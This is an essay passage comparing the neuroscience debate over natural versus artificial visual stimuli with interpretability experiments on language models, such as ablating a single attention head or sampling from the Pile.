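Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about whether to study vision with natural images or with artificial patterns such as bars and gratings. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) defends artificial patterns because the features of a natural image are correlated in complex ways, which makes it hard to tell which feature caused a neuron's response. Rust and Movshon list five elements missing from the older standard model of neurons in the primary visual cortex, and say that researchers discovered all of them with artificial stimuli. They think researchers should use natural images to test a model, then return to artificial stimuli to find out why it failed. They make an exception for exploring brain areas whose circuitry is unknown. In the same journal issue, *A natural approach to studying vision* (Felsen and Dan, 2005) questions whether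 simple stimuli alone can explain what the visual system does in real life. The two sides share a goal, which Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, define as predicting neural responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones.

Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020), in *Keep it real*, object to using natural stimuli only as a final test. They argue that models from controlled experiments often explain little outside those conditions, because variables that an experimenter separates interact in the real world. They draw on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who complained that researchers sample people to generalise to a population but don't sample stimuli the same way. They still want controlled experiments, but with hypotheses that come from natural settings. They concede that variables are correlated in natural data, and that such data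 may give less statistical power for rare phenomena. *Beyond the Lab*, a 2026 paper, credits laboratory experiments with precision but warns that simplified settings can obscure how cognition works in real contexts.

The comparison with language models fails in an important respect, because researchers can run a model twice on the same newspaper paragraph, change one attention head the second time, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. A neuroscientist can't return a brain to exactly the same state or replace one signal in it so precisely. Researchers can also draw random samples from a public training corpus such as the Pile, which comes closer to what Brunswik wanted than anyone can get by sampling human experience. They can run enough of this text to find many examples of a rare behaviour. But the Pile may still differ from what users write.

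These advantages don't remove Rust and Movshon's main objection. Changing a head shows whether it mattered for a prediction, but not which feature of the text it responded to. If the head attended to a name that was common, recent and the subject of the sentence, researchers would still have to vary those features separately to find out which one it responded to.
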